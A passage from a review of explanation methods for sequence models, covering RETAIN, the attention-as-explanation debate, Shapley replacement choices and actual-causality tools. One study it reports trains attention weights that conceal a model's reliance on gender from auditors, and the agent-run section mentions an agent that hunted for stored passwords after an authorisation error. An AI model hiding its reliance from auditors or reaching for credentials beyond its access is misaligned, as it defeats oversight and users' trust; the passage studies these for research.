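Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN, a model meant to get around these limits. It predicts heart failure from visits recorded by Sutter Health, an American health provider, with each visit represented as a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The study used 18 months of history for each of 3,884 patients who were later diagnosed with heart failure and 28,903 who were not.

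Recurrent models with attention usually run the visits through the recurrent network first and then weight the resulting states. RETAIN keeps the recurrent networks away from the content. Each code has a fixed vector u, and a visit's vector v is simply the sum of the vectors for its codes, so it contains nothing from other visits. Two recurrent networks read the visits from newest to oldest and produce only weights. One gives each visit a single weight α. The other gives it a list β of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each coordinate of v. The model then computes

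c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + α₂(β₂ ⊙ v₂) + … + α_T(β_T ⊙ v_T)

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and T is the number of visits. The log-odds of heart failure, log(p/(1 − p)), are w·c + b, where w and b are learned constants. Since every step after the weights is linear, the log-odds split into one term for each code k at each visit j:

contribution = αⱼ × w·(βⱼ ⊙ uₖ)

These contributions and b add up exactly to the log-odds.

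The formula also shows why α alone is not enough to measure a code's contribution. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate and two visits each contain one code with w·u = 2. If the first visit has α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, its code contributes 0.14. If the second has α = 0.3 and β = 0.9, its code contributes 0.54, almost four times as much, although the visit's α is less than half as large.

The restricted design reduced accuracy very little. Given one patient who developed heart failure and one who did not, RETAIN assigned the higher risk to the first 87.05% of the time, compared with 87.06% for an ordinary recurrent network and 79.0% for logistic regression on code counts.

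The contributions are exact only while α and β stay fixed, but the recurrent networks compute both from the visits, so changing the record can change them. Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record of a patient with a predicted risk of 24.7%, which lowered the risk to 21.7%. The drugs received negative contributions, but the contributions of two unchanged codes in the last visit, one for a heart-valve condition and one for a heart-rhythm condition, also shrank. The drugs' contributions therefore leave out part of the effect of adding them. Measuring the full effect requires rerunning the model without the drugs, which is occlusion. Choi and colleagues also suggest that proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk of heart failure, but a lower model output is not evidence that the drugs protected the patient.

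The paper also checked interpretability on that one patient's record. Early skin problems contributed little and recent heart problems contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect, which makes the explanation plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%, so the model uses the order.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on an input

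Unlike RETAIN, most models with attention apply their weights to states that already mix several inputs. This problem can arise with only two hours of readings.

Take the recurrent rule from the earlier hand calculation, in which the state halves every hour and the new reading is added to it. The excess readings are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2. The states are then h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. Suppose attention gives the first hour a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9:

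c = 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 4

The weights suggest that the second hour supplied 90% of the result. Writing the states in terms of the readings gives

c = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)x₁ + 0.9x₂ = 0.55x₁ + 0.9x₂

so the first reading supplies 2.2 of the 4 units and the second supplies 1.8. More than half of the result comes from the hour with a tenth of the weight, because most of the first reading's effect passes through the second state.

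Swapping the weights gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4, which is still 4. Any pair of weights that sums to 1 gives the same result, because the two states are equal. An engineer who saw the swapped weights would blame the first hour, and one who saw the original weights would blame the second, even though the predicted risk is identical.

A bidirectional LSTM reads the sequence both forwards and backwards, so each state also contains information from later inputs. Transformers have the same problem from their second layer on.

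### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights on text in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly with bidirectional LSTMs. Their tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, answering questions and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the datasets, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leaving words out. In a simpler network, where each position holds only its own word, the τ for gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Some of that rise comes from how they computed the gradients. They held the weights fixed, so in the simpler network a word's gradient is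 its weight multiplied by another factor. But agreement with leaving words out, which doesn't have this problem, also rose, by about 0.375 on average. The comparison therefore supports the objection that when a network mixes information across positions, the weight on a position may not reflect the influence of the word there. It cannot show how faithful the weights are because, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, neither gradients nor leaving words out is a true standard.

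They then kept the states fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output, even when one word had held a large weight. They also used a computer search to find weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. In many texts the search came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing the score of 0.01. Texts that the model classed as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words determine that classification.

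The search shows that very different weights can produce the same output, as in the two-hour example, which rules out the argument that the review scored 0.01 *because* the weight fell on "waste". But the search does not show that the model could have produced the other weights itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on that gap. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search because it sets the weights directly and separately for each text, whereas a real model has to compute the weights for all texts with one set of parameters. They also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

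"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether attention was needed by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so the later tests left them out. The study also compared eight models that differed only in their random starting point. For texts about patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between models, so it is less surprising that a search can find very different weights for those texts.

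In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the learned weights carry information that a different model can use. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combined its outputs using fixed weights from elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.

| Dataset | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, weights from the full model | Simple network, adversarial weights |
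|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The simple model did better with the full model's weights than with equal weights on all four datasets, so the full model's weights pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that they are faithful, because a word can be informative without the full model's output depending on it. The weights also come from a network that read the whole text, so they may give the simple model some of that context.

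The adversarial weights in the last column come from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while moving their weights away from the original's. Their results give mixed support to their claim that distant weights are difficult to learn for a whole dataset. On all four datasets they obtained an average divergence of at least 0.4 with F1 scores about as good as the original's. At a divergence of 0.65 the diabetes model's F1 fell to 0.690, but the film-review model still scored 0.905 at 0.62. The results better support the claim that searching text by text exaggerates how freely the weights can change, since the search reached greater distances with less effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

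### Weights that conceal what a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants the weights to mislead. They added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention weight on a chosen set of words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the weight falls on those words and almost zero when very little does.

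In one task, models classified people as surgeons or other physicians from their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians in the data, which encouraged models to use gender. An ordinary bidirectional LSTM was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention weight on gender words such as "Ms." and "he". When training penalized attention to those words, their weight fell to 0.08% but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Models given biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%.

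A second task gives clearer evidence that the penalised model still used the words. The label was the gender of the person described, taken directly from the pronouns. The LSTM was 63.3% accurate without the pronouns and 100% accurate with the pronouns and the penalty. The pronouns had practically no attention weight in the penalised model, so the information must have reached the output through other positions.

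A model can also get around the penalty without mixing. One model that attended directly to separate words was still 99.2% accurate with 0.8% of its weight on pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues report that models tend to enlarge the vectors of penalised words when those words cannot mix with others. This compensates for a low weight because the weighted sum also depends on the size of each vector. A weight of 0.008 on a vector of length 125 adds as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. RETAIN's contributions would reveal the larger vectors, because they multiply the weight by the content, but a heat map of weights would not.

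Hiding the reliance sometimes makes a model less accurate. In a film-review task with an irrelevant sentence attached, moving nearly all the weight off the review lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. Even so, the biography results show that a low weight does not prove a model ignores a word. In a human study, people who saw the manipulated weights believed that biased models were not using gender. An auditor therefore cannot rely on weights supplied by a developer who had a reason to disguise them. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the experiments show that weights can mislead, but not how often they do.

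### Early warning in dialogues and agent runs

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) use attention to warn that a dialogue or an agent run is likely to fail. They tested their system on customer-support chats, appointment bookings, attempts to persuade someone to donate, and agent runs in AppWorld (tasks using simulated apps) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a world described in text). Training uses only the final outcome, so nobody has to mark the turns that went wrong.

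The first stage gives each turn k a risk score sₖ between 0 and 1 and a softmax weight πₖ. Its prediction for a completed run is

r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_T s_T

Suppose a run has three turns with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The turns contribute 0.01, 0.02 and 0.72, so r is 0.75. These contributions account exactly for the prediction at this stage, because nothing happens to the sum afterwards. But a turn's contribution can differ from the effect of deleting it. Without the third turn, the softmax would give the other two weights of 0.5 each, and r would fall by 0.60 to 0.15, which is less than the turn's contribution of 0.72.

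Even here, a turn's contribution can reflect earlier turns as well as what happened at that turn. The language model that converts each turn to a vector also reads the preceding context, up to 20 recent turns. In one failed AppWorld run, an agent trying to send money received an authorisation error at turn 12 and began looking for stored passwords at turn 13. If turn 13 had a large contribution, the reason might be the error, because the vector for turn 13 also includes information from turn 12. Half of the persuasion dialogues have at most 21 turns, so their context can cover nearly everything said so far.

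The exact account ends when the system has to work live. Softmax weights for a whole run depend on turns that have not happened yet, so another network estimates each weight from the run so far. The estimated weights no longer have to sum to one. The system multiplies them by the risk scores, keeps the ten largest products and passes them, as a list E sorted by size, to a further network g:

p = σ(g(b, E, τ))

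Here p is the final failure probability, τ is the elapsed time, and b is the estimate of a separate predictor that skips the attention stage. Because g is nonlinear, the contributions in E are not shares of p. E also does not record which turn each contribution came from. If b is high, p can be high while every contribution is small, and a display of the "most influential turns" would then give the wrong reason for the warning. The last component, a learned rule for when to issue the alert, also takes the current turn's vector as a direct input. Explaining the alert would require a method such as occlusion on the whole system.

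Baidya and colleagues compared the parts using a rule that issues an alert once a score passes a threshold. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any threshold, regardless of how late the alert came.

| Dataset | Separate predictor b alone | Attention evidence alone | Combined prediction p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.695 | 0.890 | 0.813 |
| Appointment booking | 0.689 | 0.811 | 0.797 |
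| Persuasion | 0.647 | 0.745 | 0.676 |
| AppWorld | 0.748 | 0.793 | 0.768 |
| ALFWorld | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.946 |

The attention evidence alone was the most accurate on every dataset, though the persuasion test had only 102 dialogues, too few to separate the methods reliably. However, the attention evidence rises late. On a measure that rewards both accuracy and early alerts, it scored 0.118 for appointment booking, against 0.511 for the combined prediction, which also did better on the other four datasets. The component that is easier to explain is therefore less useful for early warning. Even the attention evidence is not the exact sum r, because a small additional network estimates it from the ten largest contributions.

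With the learned alert rule, the full system had the best balance of accuracy and earliness on all five datasets. Asking GPT-5.2 for a failure probability cost 1,103 to 3,749 times as much per decision. The agent runs came from models in OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families, and Baidya and colleagues leave performance on other agents to future work.

They also asked three language models to read completed failures and rate each turn's relevance to the outcome. Between 4.7% and 11.3% of turns received high ratings, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. A human rater found a similar pattern in 50 runs. The learned contributions are also concentrated, with the ten largest making up more than 90% of the total on every dataset. But the highly rated turns and the turns with the largest contributions may not be the same, and Baidya and colleagues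 caution that the concentration describes what their model learned, not which turns mattered.

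## Deciding what it means to remove an input

Occlusion, Shapley values and learned masks all compare a model's prediction with the one it would make without some input. But a trained network can't run with an input missing. The pump model, for example, needs a temperature for every hour, so an analyst who removes one has to replace it with another number, and the choice of number can affect which input ranks first.

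### Four substitutes for one temperature

Sarpong and Commey list the usual reference inputs: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or a purpose-made input such as a blurred image. A sampled value can be drawn without regard to the remaining inputs (marginal replacement) or chosen to be plausible given them (conditional replacement).

Suppose the pump model outputs the largest rise in bearing temperature from one hour to the next. The temperature stays at 58 °C up to hour 11 and then reads 66, 64 and 62 °C, so the output is 8. The analyst removes the 66 °C reading at hour 12 and scores that reading by how far the output falls.

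| Substitute | New value at hour 12 (°C) | Largest rise afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 64 | −56 |
| Average of all data | 57 | 7 | 1 |
| Marginal draws | 45, 57, 63 | 10.3 on average | −2.3 |
| Conditional draws | 60, 61, 62 | 3.7 on average | 4.3 |

Replacing the reading with zero makes the bearing appear to drop to freezing point for an hour and then heat up by 64 °C, so the original reading appears to have lowered the output. Replacing it with the average moves the rise to the next hour and hardly shrinks it. Many systems rescale each signal so that its average is zero, which makes the first two rows identical. Only the conditional draws, which lie between the neighbouring readings, smooth out the rise.

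When a signal is constant, however, a conditional draw has the same weakness as Dynamask's local average. Both replace each reading with an identical one, so every hour scores zero even if the model relies on the signal's level.

Both problems come from autocorrelation, the resemblance between neighbouring readings of the same signal. Because of it, a marginal draw for one hour usually doesn't fit the hours around it. This makes the input off-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for it may mean little. A conditional draw fits the surrounding hours but often leaves the input almost unchanged. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two kinds of replacement agree only when the inputs are independent, and hourly temperatures are far from independent.

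### Two models that agree on every real record

Take two successive temperatures, measured as deviations from their average. In all the data the later one is exactly 0.8 times the earlier one, so x₂ = 0.8x₁. Today x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1.6. Model A outputs x₂. Model B outputs

x₂ + 0.5(x₂ − 0.8x₁) = 1.5x₂ − 0.4x₁

The bracket is zero for every real record, so the two models have always agreed, and today both output 1.6.

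Computing Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of readings kept. Under marginal replacement, the missing reading averages zero, so keeping only x₁ gives 0 in Model A and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 in Model B. Under conditional replacement, an x₁ of 2 implies that x₂ is 1.6, and an x₂ of 1.6 implies that x₁ is 2, so keeping either reading alone gives the full output.

| Readings kept | Model A, marginal | Model B, marginal | Either model, conditional |
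|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| x₂ only | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Shapley values of x₁, x₂** | **0, 1.6** | **−0.8, 2.4** | **0.8, 0.8** |

Conditional replacement gives half the credit in Model A to x₁, which Model A does not use. The effect grows with the length of the record. If 30 hourly temperatures all determined one another and a model used only the newest, each would receive a thirtieth of the credit, so the temperature from 18 hours ago would receive as much credit as the newest.

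Marginal replacement gives x₁ no credit in Model A. But it also explains the two models differently, even though their predictions have always matched on real pump data, because it runs them on pairs such as (2, 0), which no pump has produced. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros gives the same numbers here because both models are linear.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. They separate the temperature of the bearing from the number that the program receives. The two bearing temperatures depend on each other, but a programmer can change one number in the input and leave the other alone. In that narrow, technical sense each number is a cause of the output. Setting a number by hand reveals nothing about the others, so the others should keep their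 usual joint distribution:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here Y is the model's output, S is the set of inputs kept, R is the set removed, and "do" marks values that someone sets rather than observes. Conditional replacement would instead use E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which mixes the effect of the kept inputs with the effects of any removed inputs that are statistically related to them.

Janzing and colleagues' simulations add less support than their argument does. They used linear models and defined the correct attribution as each input's coefficient times its deviation from the average. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones, but they were bound to, because for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, as with the −0.4 × 2 in Model B.

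On the other side, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the training data contains no such mixtures of records, so the model's behaviour on them is uncontrolled. They also hold that two models that treat real cases alike should get the same explanation. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty on using the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex, averaged over the data, nevertheless fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. An auditor who relied on marginal values would therefore have cleared the adjusted network, even though its decisions had barely changed.

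In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the records, all the numbers are near 0 or all are near 1. In the outliers, the first five are near the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector found every outlier, and an explanation counted as correct only if it ranked those five numbers highest. Marginal values failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal replacement can mix a record near 1 with a record near 0, which creates new outliers, so the detector already scores the comparison cases as abnormal. This is a serious reason for caution about marginal replacement, though the researchers defined the "correct" answer by how they built the data, not by what the detector computes.

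Frye and colleagues also show that when a model is very good, its conditional values measure how much each input improves prediction. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the ten. The first forest's conditional values matched the gains in accuracy from adding each drug to the retrained forests. These values are useful to a researcher who wants to know which drugs predict LSD use, but less useful to a developer, because any other accurate model of the same data would receive nearly the same values.

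Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist size from a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model did not use body mass index, so the marginal value of body mass index was zero. Its conditional value was not zero, because body mass index correlates with the inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional values can therefore help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even after the developer has removed the attribute.

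One of their two main experiments favours marginal Shapley values and the other favours conditional ones. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For genetics, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shares credit within each group. Marginal values gave a similar benefit when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

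As Chen and colleagues recognise, the loan result follows almost directly from the set-up, because in a linear model a marginal value measures the effect of setting an input to its average. The result still shows that someone who wants to know how this model would respond to a changed input needs marginal values.

A failure predictor's behavior outside the data also matters because "all real data" means only the data so far. If the sensor dies at the later hour and sends the average, zero, the models receive the pair (2, 0) for the first time, and Model A outputs 0 while Model B outputs −0.8. Marginal values show this difference in advance, but conditional values do not. A plant engineer worried about faulty sensors therefore has reason to want marginal values, even though a regulator checking for discrimination may want conditional ones.

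### Compromises

Marginal values also let a developer hide which inputs a model relies on. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work on models that decided solely by a sensitive attribute such as race. Researchers changed those models only where there was no data, and the attribute's marginal values disappeared. A model's behavior where there is no data can also distort an explanation by accident. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If black pixels replace the removed ones, the explanation for a photograph of a dog partly reflects that tendency.

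Taufiq and colleagues propose to set inputs by hand, as in marginal replacement, but to keep only the resulting cases that fall in a region Z where real data occur:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

In practice, they train a classifier to recognise the region. Changes to the model outside Z then cannot affect the explanation, and the values depend less on correlations than conditional ones do. The benefit shrinks when inputs closely determine one another. In the two-temperature example, let Z be a narrow band around the line x₂ = 0.8x₁. If x₁ is held at 2, only draws of x₂ close to 1.6 fall inside Z, so both readings receive about 0.8 in both models. For smooth sensor signals, the compromise is therefore close to conditional replacement.

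*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the inputs affect each other. If the earlier temperature causes the later one, setting x₁ to 2 moves x₂ to 1.6, but setting x₂ to 1.6 leaves x₁ at its average of zero. This gives (0.8, 0.8) for Model A and (0.4, 1.2) for Model B. The method distinguishes the models while still crediting the earlier reading for its effect through the later one. However, the analyst must know the causal arrangement. If a third factor drove both temperatures, the method would return the marginal values.

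### A general argument against attribution for time series

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that most attribution methods fail on time series because they confuse a reading's direct effect with an effect that passes through a later reading. It covers forecasting models and attributions averaged over many cases. The paper builds a directed acyclic graph (DAG) by drawing an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" if the inputs it identifies as influential imply the same pattern of dependence and independence as this graph.

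The paper derives two requirements from this definition. Models that give the same outputs on all real data must receive identical attributions. An input must receive an attribution of zero if it has no further bearing on the output once the other inputs are known.

Its experiments use three small models of two successive readings. The first has the form of Model A and the second has the form of Model B. The third, unlike Model A, adds a multiple of the earlier reading to the output, which makes a difference on real data. The table gives the attribution to the earlier reading. By the paper's standard, this should be zero for the first and third models and above zero for the second.

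| Method | Form of Model A | Adds the earlier reading | Form of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first four methods give wrong results only in the last column, and only if one accepts that models with the same behaviour on real data must have the same explanation. That requirement restates the "true to the data" position. Model B multiplies the earlier reading by a nonzero number, so an analyst who wants to know what the model computes would count all four results as correct.

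The charge of confusing direct and indirect effects has less support. The proof measures a reading's influence as E[f(X) | X₁] − E[f(X)], the change in the expected output once that reading is known. Marginal replacement never computes this conditional expectation. For Model A with x₁ = 2, the change is 1.6, whereas marginal replacement gives 0. The paper also states that both marginal and conditional Shapley values wrongly credit the earlier reading in a model of this form. This holds for conditional values, which gave x₁ 0.8 in the example above, but the paper's own result for KernelSHAP is 0.00. ShapTime and TS-MULE, two other methods in the experiments, did credit the earlier reading in the model with the form of Model A, giving it 1.27 and 0.01 respectively.

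The requirement of zero credit also has a problem in the noise-free case that the paper uses for the Model B comparison. If x₂ is always 0.8x₁, neither reading adds anything once the other is known. Both readings therefore lose their arrows, and a method that met the requirement would give neither of them credit for an output of 1.6. Real sensors are noisy, but a smooth signal comes close to this case, since the other 29 temperatures predict the one at hour 12 quite well.

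FIT and WinIT, which replace removed inputs with values consistent with the remaining ones, gave the earlier reading a score of zero even for the model that uses it. The paper treats this as a missed dependency and suggests better generators. It counts Dynamask as correct for all three models based on a score of 0.01, but counts the same score as an error for TS-MULE.

The paper makes a stronger case that one number per reading cannot show which later readings passed the effect on. It proposes a table with a separate number for every pair of signals and every delay, but leaves open how to compute numbers that meet both requirements.

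### When either event is enough

Even with an agreed definition of removal, one number per event can hide how events work together. Suppose a model predicts whether an insurance claim will run late, with 1 for late and 0 for on time. The record contains a handover between two offices and a missing medical report. One version of the model predicts "late" if either event is present, while another does so only if both are.

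| | Either event is enough | Both events are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one event at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Keep one event at a time | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shapley values avoid the zeros that make occlusion miss redundant events, but they are identical whether both events are needed for a "late" prediction or either is enough. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the prediction. Removing the handover is enough to turn "late" into "on time" if both events are needed, but if either is enough, the prediction stays "late" until the medical report is removed too.

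*Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combines removing inputs with keeping them. It explains models that read a history of events and predict the type and time of the next ones. Its method searches for the smallest set of past events from which the model can predict nearly as well as from the full history, and without which it predicts much worse. The paper measures this by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. By default, perplexity may be at most 11% higher than with the full history when the model is given only the chosen events, and it must be at least 1.7 or 2 times as high, depending on the setting, when the model is given only the rest.

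Liu and colleagues found that either test alone can select a set that predicts worse than the events left out. In the insurance example, when either event is enough on its own, a search for a sufficient set could stop at the handover. The added test rejects that answer because the missing report is also sufficient, so the method must select both. It also selects both when both are needed. The combined tests find all the events involved, but the resulting set does not show whether one event was enough or both were needed.

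### Over-determination, preemption and responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such cases in work on actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event that has already happened. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) applies actual causality to business processes and illustrates two patterns with medical examples.

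In over-determination, several independent causes are each sufficient for the outcome. For example, a road accident causes a severe head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have killed the patient. In preemption, one cause acts first and prevents another from having its effect. For example, a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion, but would otherwise have died of high blood potassium. Removing a single cause would not save the patient in either example, but in the second, only the allergic reaction caused the death.

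The definition that Yaacov and colleagues use can separate these cases. A set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events in X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X, while holding some set W of other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome. W may be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. The sets are chosen so that their combined size is as small as possible.

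If both insurance events are needed, each is an actual cause on its own and has responsibility 1. If either is enough, the pair is the cause, and each event has responsibility 1/2. Responsibility therefore differs between the two versions, although their Shapley values are identical.

We need the set W to handle preemption. Potassium did not kill the patient. If we hold that fact fixed and undo the allergic reaction, the patient lives. The reaction is therefore an actual cause, with responsibility 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The high potassium is not a cause, because the reaction already meets the conditions without it.

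### Responsibility in business-process predictions

Yaacov and colleagues built AC4PM (Actual Causality for Process Monitoring), a tool that estimates each event's responsibility for a classifier's prediction. A small example shows how the tool works and what counts as removing an event.

Suppose an insurer's classifier predicts "late" whenever a claim's record contains a reminder letter, and ignores everything else. The prediction to explain is for a claim whose record consists of registration, handover, reminder and payment. Every handover at this insurer leads to a reminder, and claims that go straight to assessment have neither.

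AC4PM adds variations of the claim (100 in the experiments) to the training records. The simulator that generates them is an LSTM trained to predict the next event from the events so far, so that the variations resemble records the insurer could produce. AC4PM then runs the classifier on the whole collection and picks out the records whose prediction is the opposite of the claim's. One of these records is registration, assessment, approval and payment, which the classifier predicts will be on time.

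For each such record, AC4PM looks for the shortest opening after which all matching records in the collection have the same prediction. Claims that open with registration have mixed predictions, but those that continue with assessment are all predicted to be on time. Within those two steps, only the handover differs from the original claim, so it becomes a candidate cause. AC4PM discards a candidate S if it finds another record in which only part of S changes the prediction. Each event in a remaining candidate scores 1/(1 + |S|), and an event that appears in several candidates keeps its highest score. The handover scores 1/2 and the reminder scores 0.

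Yet the classifier reads only the reminder, so this result reverses the roles of the two events in the classifier's computation. It is still defensible as an account of the classifier's behaviour on real records, because the prediction is settled at the handover. Yaacov and colleagues deliberately restrict AC4PM to records that the process could produce, which avoids off-distribution inputs. But this restriction means that AC4PM can credit an event that the classifier never uses, as conditional replacement did with Model A.

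The algorithm also simplifies the theory by always leaving W empty, because holding later events fixed could produce an impossible record. AC4PM therefore lacks the step that resolves preemption. If the allergic reaction and the high potassium were both events in a record, changing the reaction alone would not prevent the patient's death, so the smallest candidate would contain both, and the two would receive equal scores. Yaacov and colleagues acknowledge that an empty W can overstate some events' responsibility. A smaller change is that the algorithm adds 1 to the size of S, where the definition with W empty would use the size alone, which changes the scores but not the ranking.

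They tested AC4PM on 22 datasets from a standard benchmark, covering processes such as traffic fines, hospital records and treatment for sepsis. Several datasets share the same records and differ only in the outcome to predict. The largest has 129,615 records, and the longest record has 1,814 events. The classifiers were a simple neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Neither is a sequence model, because both receive the record as one flat row of numbers. AC4PM needs only a model's predictions, so it could also be applied to a sequence model.

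The study compared AC4PM with KernelSHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. For each dataset, the researchers explained ten correctly predicted records ten times each. They measured stability as the similarity of the explanations across repeated runs. To measure size, they added events in order of rank until every record in the dataset that shared those events had the same prediction, and noted what fraction of the record this took. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets, which leaves ten where all three methods finished. Counting the published results dataset by dataset gives this picture:

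| AC4PM's result | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Most stable of the methods that finished | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22, and one tie |
| Most stable where all three finished | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, and one tie |
| Smaller explanations than LIME | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Smaller explanations than KernelSHAP | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Yaacov and colleagues report that AC4PM is the most stable method on most datasets for both classifiers, and that its explanations are consistently smaller than those of LIME and KernelSHAP. The counts support the claim about size against LIME, and the claim about stability for the neural network. They support neither claim against KernelSHAP on the datasets where it finished. AC4PM's clearest advantage over KernelSHAP is that it can handle the larger datasets, though slowly. Its average time per explanation ranged from 0.03 seconds to more than 11 minutes, while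 LIME never took more than 41 seconds.

Small explanations may also be easier to obtain in some datasets than in others. One dataset has 577 records with 576 different sequences of events, so a few events can pass the size test just because hardly any other record shares them. This makes the absolute sizes hard to interpret, though it does not explain why LIME needed far more events on the same data.

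Neither measure tests whether the named events are the right ones. For example, a method that always named the first event in the record would be perfectly stable. Yaacov and colleagues leave comparison with known correct explanations to future work.

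## Testing a method on data where the answer is known

Nobody knows which events in a real record a correct explanation would name, so researchers use synthetic data. They generate sequences of noise, insert a signal at chosen positions, and label each sequence based only on that signal. A model that learns to predict the labels has presumably found the signal, so an attribution method should identify the positions that contain it.

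Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides a software package for building such tests. Each series is a sum

x = n + f

where n is a background, such as random noise, and f is the planted pattern, which is zero outside a chosen window. The package stores the window as a row of ones and zeros called a mask. In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps of noise. A window of 30 steps at a random position contains a smooth pulse in one class and a wave that repeats every ten steps in the other. The analyst trains a model on 200 series, checks that it classifies 50 new ones accurately, runs the attribution method on those 50 and compares the results with the masks.

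### Scoring an attribution against the mask

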